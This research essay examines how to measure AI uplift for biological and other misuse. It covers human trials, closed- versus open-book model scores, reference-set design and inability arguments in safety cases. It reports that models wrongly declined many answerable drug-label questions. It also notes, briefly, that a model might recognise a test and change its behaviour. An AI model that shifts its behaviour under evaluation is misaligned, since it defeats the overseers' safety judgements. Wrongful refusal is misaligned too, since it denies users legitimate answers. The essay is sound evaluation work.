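uplift = (score of people with references and a model) − (score of people with references alone)

Neither term includes the model's own score. People using the model may score below its 80% if they ask poor questions or reject its correct answers, or above 80% if they catch its mistakes.

Most studies of misuse give the comparison group internet access. In an early example, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours for five written research tasks, which experts marked out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

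GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and a study of this size could detect only very large effects. The experts' larger gain may have little to do with expertise, because only they had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI also found that much of the information was easy to find online, so a model's ability to supply it is weak evidence of uplift.

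### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

Two studies from February 2026 made the same comparison with much stronger models and got very different results. The first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, mostly with arts or social science backgrounds, worked through six sets of questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and they typically did one longer task each in a single condition.

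The internet group could use ordinary search but had to avoid AI summaries. The other group could also use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task.

| Task set | Time limit | Internet only | Internet and models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
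| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| DNA fragment design (ABC-Bench) | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | No comparison |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | No comparison |

The group with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The main result is that these novices were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so people with models gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers.

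The internet seems to have helped the comparison group little on the hardest questions. Each item in the Virology Capabilities Test lists four to ten statements, and a person must mark every one correctly. Random marking would succeed on one in 16 of the four-statement items (6%) and on fewer of the longer ones. The group's score of 5.1% may therefore be little better than guessing, even with up to 90 minutes to search. They apparently couldn't find or understand the right references.

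Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four sets where Zhang and colleagues could compare them, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the result might have been different with equal time. On the fourth set, about molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with models scored 25.3%. The best model available to the novices scored 49.2% on that set when working alone, almost twice their score.

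The large effect is convincing for these questions, but it is less certain to hold for other people, since the same ten participants did six of the eight sets. A few participants also found questions from two public benchmarks posted online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one benchmark early and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other.

### Novices in a laboratory

The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such help carries over to physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers. The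 trial ran for eight weeks from June 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each.

Participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. They told participants what to achieve but gave them no protocols. Participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

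The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%) did so. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

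The interval is wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is weak evidence that models don't help, although it counts against a very large effect.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group (*p* = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had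 a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended, so the trial mostly tested models from the first half of 2025.

### What later studies add

No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the 2025 participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 of them joined the pieces correctly. This suggested that a lack of hands-on skill had held back the other 44.

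Many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. Their notebooks showed that 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded at the bench, so the success rate there may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%) instead of 12 in 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

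Better advice could therefore produce more uplift in a new trial. The size of the increase is uncertain because these counts cover only the model group, and the internet-only group also had to choose the right DNA.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, desk-based study in which non-experts wrote plans in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group had a search engine, another had a model from the start, and a third used a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with a model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

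Some plans written with a model received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but good output was not enough to show uplift, and Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological scenarios. Their test of revision is weaker because it compares the third group's second-day plans with its own first-day plans. The search-only group didn't return for a second day, so the comparison can't separate the model's help from the benefit of extra time.

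### Why desk and laboratory results differ

One explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that finding instructions isn't the hard part of biology. Even moving liquid with a pipette depends on the angle of the tip, the speed and the thickness of the liquid, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right. A model can describe the technique without giving a novice the skill to carry it out.

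Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. The 2025 trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher. Participants did badly on the DNA task partly because of choices they made on paper. Tacit knowledge probably explains only some of the difference between desk and laboratory results.

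Novices may also be unable to tell when a model is wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A wrong answer loses one mark in a set of separate questions, but it can waste several days in a laboratory. In this trial, a person who couldn't keep cells alive couldn't begin the virus task.

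The length of the task also affects whether a study can detect a model's help. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises the chance of success at each of two steps from 50% to 60% but doesn't affect a third step, at which 10% succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three rises from 2.5% to 3.6%. With 77 people in each group, that is about two successes without the model and three with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A desk study that scored the two easier steps separately would be much more likely to detect the help.

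### What internet access leaves uncontrolled

Two people with "internet access" may read different things. One might find a clear protocol in ten minutes, while the other spends the afternoon on a forum thread with the wrong answer. The web also changes, so a later study can't reproduce the same conditions.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that search engines increasingly include AI and that AI writes some of the pages they find. The comparison group may therefore get help from a model without opening a chatbot. People can also use AI at home after a session. In the laboratory trial, which blocked known AI tools on the study's devices and network, four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI to study. Excluding these four didn't change the conclusions.

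The rules can also leave the comparison group worse off than people without AI would be in real life. Hong and colleagues let participants read discussion forums but not post questions, and blocked email and messaging. Participants therefore couldn't ask other people for help, as someone outside the trial might well do.

Even a clean comparison between a model and the internet can't show whether the model helped people find the right source or use it. In the invented example below, nobody can succeed without a particular paper. Two models each triple the success rate, one by raising the share of people who find the paper from 30% to 90%, and the other by tripling the share who can use it once they have it.

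| What the model improves | Internet only | Internet and model | Paper supplied, no model | Paper supplied, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the paper | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% | 60% | 60% |
| Using the paper | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% | 30% | 90% |

An internet-based study would report an uplift of 36 points for both models. For someone who already has the paper, the first model provides no uplift and the second provides an uplift of 60 points.

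### Giving both groups the same documents

There appears to be no published trial designed to make this comparison. The closest is the Long-Form Virology task in Zhang and colleagues' study, in which both groups received the published paper behind the method they had to apply. Participants had two hours to study the paper and up to 11 more hours for six related tasks. Of the study's eight task sets, this was the only one on which models didn't help. The internet group averaged 58.2%, and the group with models averaged 53.4%.

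Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper meant participants had to read it rather than search for literature. People from the same technical group received no such paper for the DNA fragment task, and models raised their scores on that task by 61 points. This fits the idea that models had mainly been helping people find information, as in the first row of the table above.

This is weak evidence, though, because only about 15 people did the task and the two tasks differ in many ways besides the paper. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, and some models refused to help. Participants had the paper, but it isn't clear whether they gave it to their models.

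A proper trial could randomly assign novices to four groups: internet only, internet and a model, a fixed reference set only, and the same reference set and a model. The last two groups could not search the web, and the last group's model would have every file in the set. The set could be the yeast manual and a few papers, and the task could be to diagnose 20 failed cultures whose explanations appear nowhere in the set. Comparing the last two groups would show the model's uplift for people who already have the documents. Comparing that uplift with the uplift between the first two groups would show how much it depends on whether people have to find the material themselves.

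The researchers should also run the model alone on the same 20 cultures with the same files. They could then see how well the open-book score and the uplift figure predict each other on identical material. Logs of which pages people opened would help to explain failures by separating people who never reached the right page from those who misread it.

Such a trial would need more people than most studies have had. If half of the group with documents alone succeeded, a trial would need about 120 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 20-point difference between the two uplifts would take roughly twice as many in each of the four groups. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a ten-person pilot, warns that such measurements are expensive and slow while AI systems change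 quickly. A desk-based trial with harmless tasks would avoid much of the cost and could start while the models were still current, though it couldn't show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory.

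## How to choose the reference materials

The result of the proposed four-group trial would depend heavily on the shared reference set. People might diagnose nearly every failed culture with a good manual, but hardly any with a few pages from a baking forum. The same problem arises when a model takes an open-book test alone. The evaluator has to decide whose access to simulate, what that person could find and recognise as useful, how much material to supply, who selects it, and whether to include wrong or irrelevant documents.

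### Whose access to simulate

Developers' published policies often give little help in choosing reference materials. Zhang compared how twelve developers' safety policies describe the people who might misuse a model. Magic's cyber policy describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft's refers to a "low-skilled actor", and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker. An evaluator could draw up a reading list from Magic's description, since three months is long enough to work through several textbooks. But two evaluators who started from "low-skilled actor" could build very different reference sets and both call them realistic.

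Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an attacker, each with four or five levels: skill with AI models, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure (the equipment, data and premises already available), money and time. The attributes can vary independently, so a small extremist cell might have little money but a lot of knowledge and time.

The taxonomy describes people but doesn't specify what they would read. The table below applies it to three imaginary people or groups who want to grow yeast. The levels in the first four rows are Zhang's, and the last two rows are inferences from them.

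| | Novice | Expert | Well-funded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | None that is relevant | Can do the work and fix problems unaided | Mastery, in at least one member |
| Skill with AI | Types prompts into an existing product | Runs a model on their own equipment | Connects models to tools and document collections |
| Infrastructure | Public resources only | A university library and laboratory | Its own laboratory and servers |
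| Money and time | Under $1,000, up to a week | Up to $50,000, one to six months | $1 million or more, over six months |
| Likely reference set | A dozen web pages and a free manual, some of them wrong | Two textbooks, fifty papers and personal laboratory notes | Thousands of documents, including unpublished records |
| How the model gets it | Pasted into a chat | A folder of files | A purpose-built search tool |

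A public document belongs in the novice's set only if a novice would find it and see that it matters. When a yeast culture fails, a novice might search for "yeast not growing" and end up on a baking forum, while a microbiologist would look for a table of the temperatures that kill yeast. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that internet access alone gave novices little help with the hardest virology questions.

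However, a model can change what the novice finds. If it suggests the search terms a microbiologist would use, the novice may end up with the same documents as the microbiologist. A reference set that novices gathered without help could therefore understate the risk from a model that is good at directing a search. An evaluator could ask some novices to gather documents alone and others to gather them with the model under test, then compare the two groups' sets.

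### Who selects the documents, and how many

An expert who has seen the questions can choose the pages most relevant to them. The model's score with such a *curated* set approaches the best it could do with any documents, though an expert can overlook a useful source or choose one that helps people more than models. Curated sets therefore suit an inability argument, since a model that attempts every task and fails with the best available documents will probably also fail with worse ones. A high score is harder to interpret, since few people misusing a model would have an expert to choose their documents.

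Good selection can make a large difference, as *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) found with 90 physics problems from international olympiads. A language model with access to the official solutions picked relevant passages from eleven textbooks. It then wrote guidance on which concepts, formulae and examples to use, and in what order, without giving the answer. In single attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 40.0% of the problems without the guidance and 63.3% with it. The guidance provides more help than a reference set alone would, because it also tells the model how to combine the passages.

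Results may also depend on who or what wrote the guidance. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, solved none of the problems without guidance and all of them with it when allowed eight attempts. When a different language model wrote the guidance from the same textbooks, Qwen3-8B solved 62.2%. This comparison favors the original guidance, because Chen and colleagues had kept only the problems on which it worked. Still, reporting only that the model had the textbooks would not adequately describe either condition.

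The alternative is a *collected* set, which people at the simulated skill level gather themselves. The evaluator tells them the goal but not the test questions, gives them a realistic amount of time, and keeps whatever they would have kept. Each person's documents should form a separate set. Pooling documents from ten novices would produce a better collection than any one of them had, and the test would no longer represent a novice working alone.

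The amount of material also affects the score. A longer set is more likely to contain the answer but also contains more irrelevant text, which lowered accuracy in *NanoKnow*. If the curated set has 50 pages and the collected set has 400, any difference between their scores could come from length as well as quality. Setting the same page limit for both reduces this problem. Adding the pages the novice didn't find to the collected set and rerunning the test would then show how much of the remaining difference comes from those pages.

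### Whether to include bad documents

Real reference collections contain mistakes, outdated advice and pages that contradict one another. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) tested how models handle such problems using 24 fictional criminal, medical and financial case files, each 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long. Later entries in a file may invalidate earlier ones, as when a laboratory sample turns out to be contaminated, and the model has to work out which conclusions still hold. The best system working from the files answered 22.4% of the questions correctly. When models instead received an orderly record of the facts and how they depended on one another, the best score was 54.6%. The models therefore struggled with the reasoning as well as with the files.

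If the evaluation is meant to show that a model can't do a task, leaving out bad documents is the cautious choice, because they lower the score and a determined person might replace them with good ones. If it is meant to simulate a novice, bad documents belong in the set. An evaluator can do both by running the test with only good documents, then again with a known number of flawed pages added, such as the American recipe in the yeast example that gives 110 degrees without a unit. The drop in score shows how vulnerable the model is to bad sources, which an uncontrolled mixture of good and bad pages can't show.

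### Screening for answers the model already knows

A question that a model can answer without the document is a poor test of how well the model reads. Arya gave GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each of RECON's 1,604 questions without the case file, and removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two of the models answered correctly. This left 1,414 questions for the main test.

Because the case files are fictional, the models probably got these questions right by guessing or by using general knowledge, rather than by remembering the answers. Luck alone could account for many of them. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that at least two are right is

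3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 0.156

or nearly 16%. The true chance rate for RECON is lower, because some questions have no options to choose from and the models could decline to answer. But a screen like this may discard good questions while missing ones that only the tested model knows. A stricter version would ask the tested model four times, with the options in a different order each time, and flag the question only if every answer is right. A model that guessed afresh each time would pass by luck once in 256 questions.

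On a dangerous capability test, discarding the flagged items could also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model already knows 30 of 100 answers and can work out half of the other 70 with the documents. It scores 65%. If the evaluator discards the 30 items it knew, the score falls to 50%, even though knowledge from training is just as useful to a misuser. The flagged items should stay in the overall open-book score, and a separate score on the remaining items can show what the documents contributed.

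### Removing answers from the documents

Chen and colleagues also took 88 difficult problems from the physics textbooks themselves. Models in their study could train on the textbooks, so the researchers had to remove those problems and their answers before training. They replaced each problem with a marker in a first pass, then removed the solutions in a second. The solutions were harder to locate. One textbook gathers them all at the end, another has a separate solutions manual, and a third runs the answers for every chapter together in a single paragraph.

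They then searched the edited textbooks for 40-character strings from the problems and solutions and found no matches. The same procedure would work for documents supplied during a test, but it detects only exact copying. It could miss an answer shorter than 40 characters, such as "45°", a reworded solution that might share no long string with the original, or a worked example that solves the same problem with different numbers.

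Chen and colleagues used fixed rules to remove answers from their written guidance and had the language model check it for leaks in a separate review. Guidance that failed was rewritten up to twice, and the rules then removed any remaining leaks. The model's review can catch some paraphrases that a text search would miss, if the model recognises them.

Some answers may belong in the reference materials for a misuse test. A real yeast manual may have a troubleshooting table that lists "liquid too hot" as a cause of failure, and anyone who owns the manual can use it. Deleting the table makes the test harder than the real task, as blocking protocol websites can. An answer key or stray marking scheme is different because no real user would have it. A sensible rule is to remove material that is in the set only because of the test, and to report results separately for items whose answers appear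 in ordinary documents.

### Checking that the documents contain the answers

The opposite fault is a reference set that doesn't cover the questions. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, checked for this fault in the text collections released with the WMDP benchmark for unlearning research. They searched the texts for every word of at least seven characters in each correct answer, excluding common words. They found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the 1,273 biology questions but for only 46.1% of the 1,987 cyber questions.

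Many of the matches were coincidences. Hu and colleagues read the first five cyber matches and found only one where the text taught something relevant. In another match, the answer concerned a special character in a password, and the text used the word "specially" in a passage about the memory of a phone's graphics chip. They estimate that the texts really cover about 10 to 15% of the cyber questions.

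That estimate is very uncertain. One-fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, slightly below their range. The 95% confidence interval for one success out of five is about 0.5% to 72%, so coverage could be from almost nothing to a third of the cyber questions, even if the five were a random sample. Hu and colleagues read none of the biology matches, so the 92.9% may also be much too high. The method can also miss real coverage, because an answer made up of numbers or short words has no keyword to search for.

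If an evaluator supplied these texts with the cyber questions, the gap between closed-book and open-book scores would probably be small because the texts lack the answers. The evaluator could then wrongly conclude that the model can't use documents. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by basing each question on a particular abstract.

For questions that already exist, StudyBench offers a more reliable check than keywords. A language model lists the facts and methods that the official solution requires, and a search finds candidate passages for each. The language model then scores each passage from 0 to 3 for how well it covers the point and copies a supporting quotation. A program rejects any quotation that doesn't appear in the passage, and only passages that score 2 or 3 count. The language model still judges relevance, so a person should reread a random sample.

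### One set of drug labels under several conditions

*FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) shows how an evaluator can vary the material supplied with a single set of questions. The benchmark has about 17,000 questions on 700 official US drug labels, which are long technical documents averaging nearly 7,700 tokens. A language model wrote the questions from selected passages, and reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped define which ones were useful. Factual questions require one section of a label, and cross-section questions require two.

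The table gives accuracy for some of the ten models tested. Each cell lists factual questions first and cross-section questions second.

| Model | Question only | Whole label | Only the relevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2% / 0.3% | 50.0% / 25.6% | 77.7% / 66.8% |
| Qwen-32B | 18.6% / 37.0% | 53.0% / 47.3% | 78.6% / 79.6% |
| Claude Opus | 36.9% / 39.3% | 56.2% / 42.7% | 79.4% / 72.8% |
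| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% / 51.5% | 54.6% / 46.1% | 81.0% / 80.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2% / 45.2% | 54.1% / 41.7% | 81.7% / 80.6% |

On cross-section questions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse with the whole label than with no label, but both scored over 80% when they received only the relevant passages. An evaluator who ran only the first two conditions might conclude that the document was useless to the models. They did worse with the whole label partly because they often declined to answer. GPT-5.1 wrongly declined 31% of the cross-section questions in that condition, and GPT-5.2 wrongly declined 37%. The whole-label condition also required the models to cite passages, so the instructions differed as well as the material.

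Length probably contributed too. Across models, factual accuracy was clearly lower on longer labels (a correlation of −0.57).

For retrieval, Xiong and colleagues tested only the search step. The best method's top ten passages, out of about 46 in an average label, included 81% of the relevant passages for factual questions and 90% for cross-section ones. The models didn't then answer from these passages, but the retrieval formula gives a rough prediction. For GPT-5.2 on factual questions, it is

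0.81 × 0.817 + 0.19 × 0.292 = 0.72

This is 18 points higher than its score with the whole label. The true figure could well be lower, because the formula doesn't account for the harm done by the irrelevant passages among the ten.

A further 3,935 questions are about terms that don't appear in the label, so the correct response is to decline. Most of the models declined at least 96% of the time, but Claude Opus made up answers to 22.6% of these questions. These questions differ from the answerable ones, so the results can't be compared item by item. To make that comparison, an evaluator could delete the relevant passages from a label and repeat the original question. Labels often state the same fact in several places, so the evaluator would also have to check that no remaining passage supplied the answer.

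In a dangerous capability test, evaluators could better explain a success by removing the passage that contains the answer and testing the model again. A model that still answers correctly must have remembered the answer, inferred it from related text or guessed. Keeping the source document away from misusers would then offer little protection.

### When the reference set is itself a hazard

The qualities that make a reference set on a dangerous subject good for testing also make it risky to keep. Every document in it may be public, but an expert has picked out the right ones and perhaps put them in order, which novices find especially hard to do. If the set leaked, it might help someone cause harm even without an AI model. A set that novices collected is less of a concern, because other novices could assemble something similar.

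The material can leak in several ways. Pasting it into a commercial model gives the developer a copy, and an agent with web access could put parts of it into a search query. Test transcripts may quote it at length. An evaluator can reduce these risks by running the model on an isolated computer or agreeing with the developer that it will keep no logs, by switching off web access, and by protecting the transcripts as carefully as the documents.

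Publishing the method without revealing the documents is difficult. Chen and colleagues withheld their textbooks for copyright reasons but released scripts that rebuild the collection from a reader's own copies. Releasing such scripts for a hazardous collection would defeat the purpose of withholding it, since even a list of titles would reveal most of the expert's selection. The evaluator could instead publish the number, type and length of the documents, who chose them, and how many items they covered. A digital fingerprint of the files would let an authorised auditor confirm later that nobody had changed them.

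Zhang notes that secrecy makes a test's quality harder to verify and its results harder to compare with others. A government institute could hold one restricted set and run it on several developers' models, which would at least make those results comparable.

Harmless proxies, such as material about yeast, avoid most of these problems. Finding a page, understanding it and noticing a missing unit take much the same skills for yeast as for a dangerous organism. The main objection is that a model may behave differently on the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken models could read ordinary text but failed on biological threats. A test on yeast would not have revealed that failure, nor would it reveal refusals or gaps in the background knowledge that the dangerous subject requires.

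Testing with harmless materials first can limit how often anyone needs a hazardous collection. If a model does well on a demanding harmless proxy such as ProtocolQA2, a hazardous set would add little evidence that the model could explain a dangerous document. A hazardous set becomes useful when the developer wants to claim that the model can't do the dangerous task, or that a safeguard works even when the user supplies documents. Even then, a small restricted test may be enough.

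### A specification for a harmless proxy

The specification below uses failed yeast cultures to test how much a novice's documents help a model.

| Decision | Specification |
|---|---|
| Person simulated | Works alone, has baked bread but never studied biology, and has one week and less than $1,000 |
| Task | Name the one fault that made a culture fail |
| Items | 60 written records of real cultures, each with one deliberate fault |
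| Collected sets | Five such people each spend three hours gathering up to 200 pages, without seeing the records |
| Assisted sets | Five others do the same with the help of the model under test |
| Curated set | A yeast biologist who has seen the records picks up to 200 pages from public sources |
| Flawed set | The curated set with ten of its irrelevant pages replaced by pages that contain known errors |
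| Answer-absent set | The curated set without the passages that the items require |
| Runs | Every item with the question only and with each set, five attempts each, with no web access and the same instructions |
| Marking | Two people who don't know the condition compare each answer with the known fault and count refusals separately |

The evaluator grows the cultures specially for the test, so the evaluator knows each correct answer and no model has seen the records before. The question-only runs are the closed-book screen. If the model identifies the right fault in all five attempts, the evaluator flags the item but keeps it in the overall score.

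Before the open-book runs, a program searches every set for 40-character strings from the records and their answers. A person with no biology training then spends five minutes per item trying to copy an answer out of the curated set. If they succeed because of an ordinary troubleshooting table, the evaluator keeps the table and marks the item as easy. Finally, for each item, a reviewer copies the required passages out of every set, or notes that they are missing, and a program confirms that the quotations are genuine.

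In an invented example, the curated set covers 55 of the 60 items and a typical collected set covers 30. The model answers 80% of the covered items correctly and 20% of the others. It therefore gets 44 + 1 = 45 items right (75%) with the curated set and 24 + 6 = 30 (50%) with the collected set. The 25-point difference comes entirely from what the novices failed to find. If the assisted sets covered 50 items, the model would get 40 + 2 = 42 right (70%), so help with searching would have recovered most of what the novices missed.

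Sixty items give only a rough answer, because the standard error of a 50% score is about 6.5 points. Repeated attempts at the same items reduce this error only slightly, but using 240 items would halve it. The evaluator should also report the score for each collector's set, since the five collectors may differ a great deal. Nothing in the test is hazardous, so the evaluator could publish all of it, but holding back half of the records would leave some that future models are unlikely to have seen in training.

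## Which question about misuse each score answers

The yeast specification would produce one score for the question alone and another for the question with each set of documents. Averaging them would be a mistake, because each score measures what the model could do for a different person. The table lists the conclusions each kind of result does and doesn't support.

| Result | Question about misuse | Inference it permits | Inference it doesn't permit |
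|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book score | What can the model offer someone with no documents? | If high, the knowledge is in the model, and withholding documents won't remove it | If low, the model is no use to someone who has documents |
| Score with an oracle passage | What can it do for someone who already has the right text? | If high, it can understand and apply that text | The person would have found the text, or needed help with it |
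| Score with a larger reference set | What can it do for someone who has the right text somewhere in a pile? | If high, it can also pick out the relevant pages | It could find material outside the pile |
| Retrieval score | Can it find and use material for someone who has none? | If high, it can get answers when it has a search tool | The answers came from searching rather than memory |
| Closed–open gap | How much do documents help the model? | If large, the model mainly lacked information | The model helps people by the same amount |
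| Uplift | How much does the model help people who have references anyway? | The model changed results for these people on these tasks | It would do the same for other people, or a later model would |

A closed-book test matches few people's situation, since anyone who can use a chatbot can usually use a search engine too. The main exception is someone running a downloaded model on a computer without internet access.

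Xiong and colleagues treat the model's score when it is given only the relevant passages as an approximate upper bound. A real user might still exceed it by asking follow-up questions and trying again, which a test with one attempt per question doesn't allow.

Retrieval scores combine what a model can answer without tools and what it gains by searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) separates the two by testing search agents with their tools switched off. On BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require web browsing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without tools and gained 49.4 points from searching. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools but gained only 28.5 points. Someone who just wants an answer won't care whether the model searched for it, but a developer considering restricting the search tool should, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro could still answer about a fifth of the questions without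 it, and MiniMax M2.5 could answer more.

The same uncertainty affects tests in which the evaluator supplies the text. According to *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), you can't tell from ordinary open-book accuracy whether a correct answer came from the text or from the model's training. The paper proposes testing the same examples without the evidence, with the full context, with retrieved passages and with the evidence isolated. These conditions are close to the four in the yeast example.

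### Why a 60-point gap can mean 15 points of uplift

None of the model's own scores is an uplift figure, even when an evaluator has all of them. Suppose a study of failed yeast cultures produces these invented results:

| Who explains the failure | Correct explanations |
|---|---|
| Model, question only | 10% |
| Model with documents | 70% |
| Person with documents | 20% |
| Person with documents and model | 35% |

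Out of 100 cultures, people with the documents explain 20 correctly, and people who also have the model explain 35, so the model's uplift is 15 points.

The 60-point figure is the closed–open gap (70 − 10). The model worked alone for both scores, so the gap measures how much the documents help the model. Reporting it as uplift would credit the model with the documents' contribution and leave out the person.

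The gap can also change while uplift stays the same. If the model had scored 60% without documents, the gap would be only 10 points. Both groups of people would still have the documents, so they could still score 20% and 35%.

Another tempting figure is 50 points, the difference between the model with documents and the person with documents. This would equal the uplift if people handed the whole task to the model and accepted every answer. Suppose instead that they use the model's answer for a share *a* of the cultures and their own answer for the rest, regardless of how hard each one is. Their success rate is then

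*a* × 0.70 + (1 − *a*) × 0.20

This equals 0.35 when *a* is 0.3, so the people in the example do as well as if they had used the model's answer for three cultures in ten. If they used it for eight in ten, they would score 60%, an uplift of 40 points, with no change in the model or its open-book score.

An uplift of this size is also hard to measure. With 100 people in each group and one culture per person, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 27 points.

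### What high and low scores can support

High and low scores are not equally strong evidence in a claim about safety.

Premise 1: An inability argument must hold under the conditions that a real misuser could arrange.

Premise 2: For many tasks, a misuser can get relevant documents and give them to the model.

Premise 3: A model that does badly without a text may do well with it.

Conclusion 1: For those tasks, a low closed-book score can't support an inability argument by itself.

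If a model makes a full effort, doesn't refuse, and still fails with the best documents a misuser could get, then the failure can't be due to missing documents, safeguards or lack of effort.

Conclusion 2: A low open-book score under those conditions is stronger evidence of inability than a low closed-book score.

Premise 5: Uplift is the difference between how well people do with the model and without it, and an open-book score measures neither.

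Conclusion 3: A high open-book score doesn't establish uplift.

The *Deep Ignorance* results support premise 3, since the filtered models scored near chance without the abstract and slightly below the baseline with it. Premise 2 is the easiest to dispute for a particular task. If the only useful source were a company's unpublished records, a low closed-book score would matter more, at least until the records leaked.

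Closed-book tests are often used in safety cases as part of what *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls an indirect inability argument, which aims to show that the model lacks a skill the dangerous act requires. When the tests measure proxy knowledge, the argument is that the act requires certain facts and the model doesn't know them. Its weak point is the assumption that the model must know the facts itself, since a user can paste them in.

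The skills the paper discusses include strategic planning, which is harder to supply in a document than a fact such as the temperature at which yeast dies. A low score on a good test of planning should therefore change less when the model is given documents than a low score on a test of facts. Documents can still help with planning, since the written guidance in StudyBench listed which steps to take and in what order, and models' scores rose.

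Evaluators will rarely satisfy premise 4 completely. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews a safety case that depends partly on a model's inability to act covertly. It lists possible "defeaters", or reasons that a claim might fail. One is that tools, memory and accumulated context might add abilities that the tested model lacked. Another is that a model might recognise the test and change its behaviour. Both remain open, and the review rates them as serious for the inability argument. An evaluator can reduce the first problem by supplying good documents and tools, but better ones may appear after release.

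A low open-book score also does not fully rule out uplift, because a person can try a model's second and third suggestions as well as its first. An evaluator who wants to rule it out should therefore score all the suggestions.

Zhang quotes a broader form of the asymmetry from David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at Mila, a Canadian research institute. Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. The first half of that claim needs qualifying for open-book tests, because a high score shows that the model can do the task, but whether that makes it dangerous depends partly on what people could do without the model.

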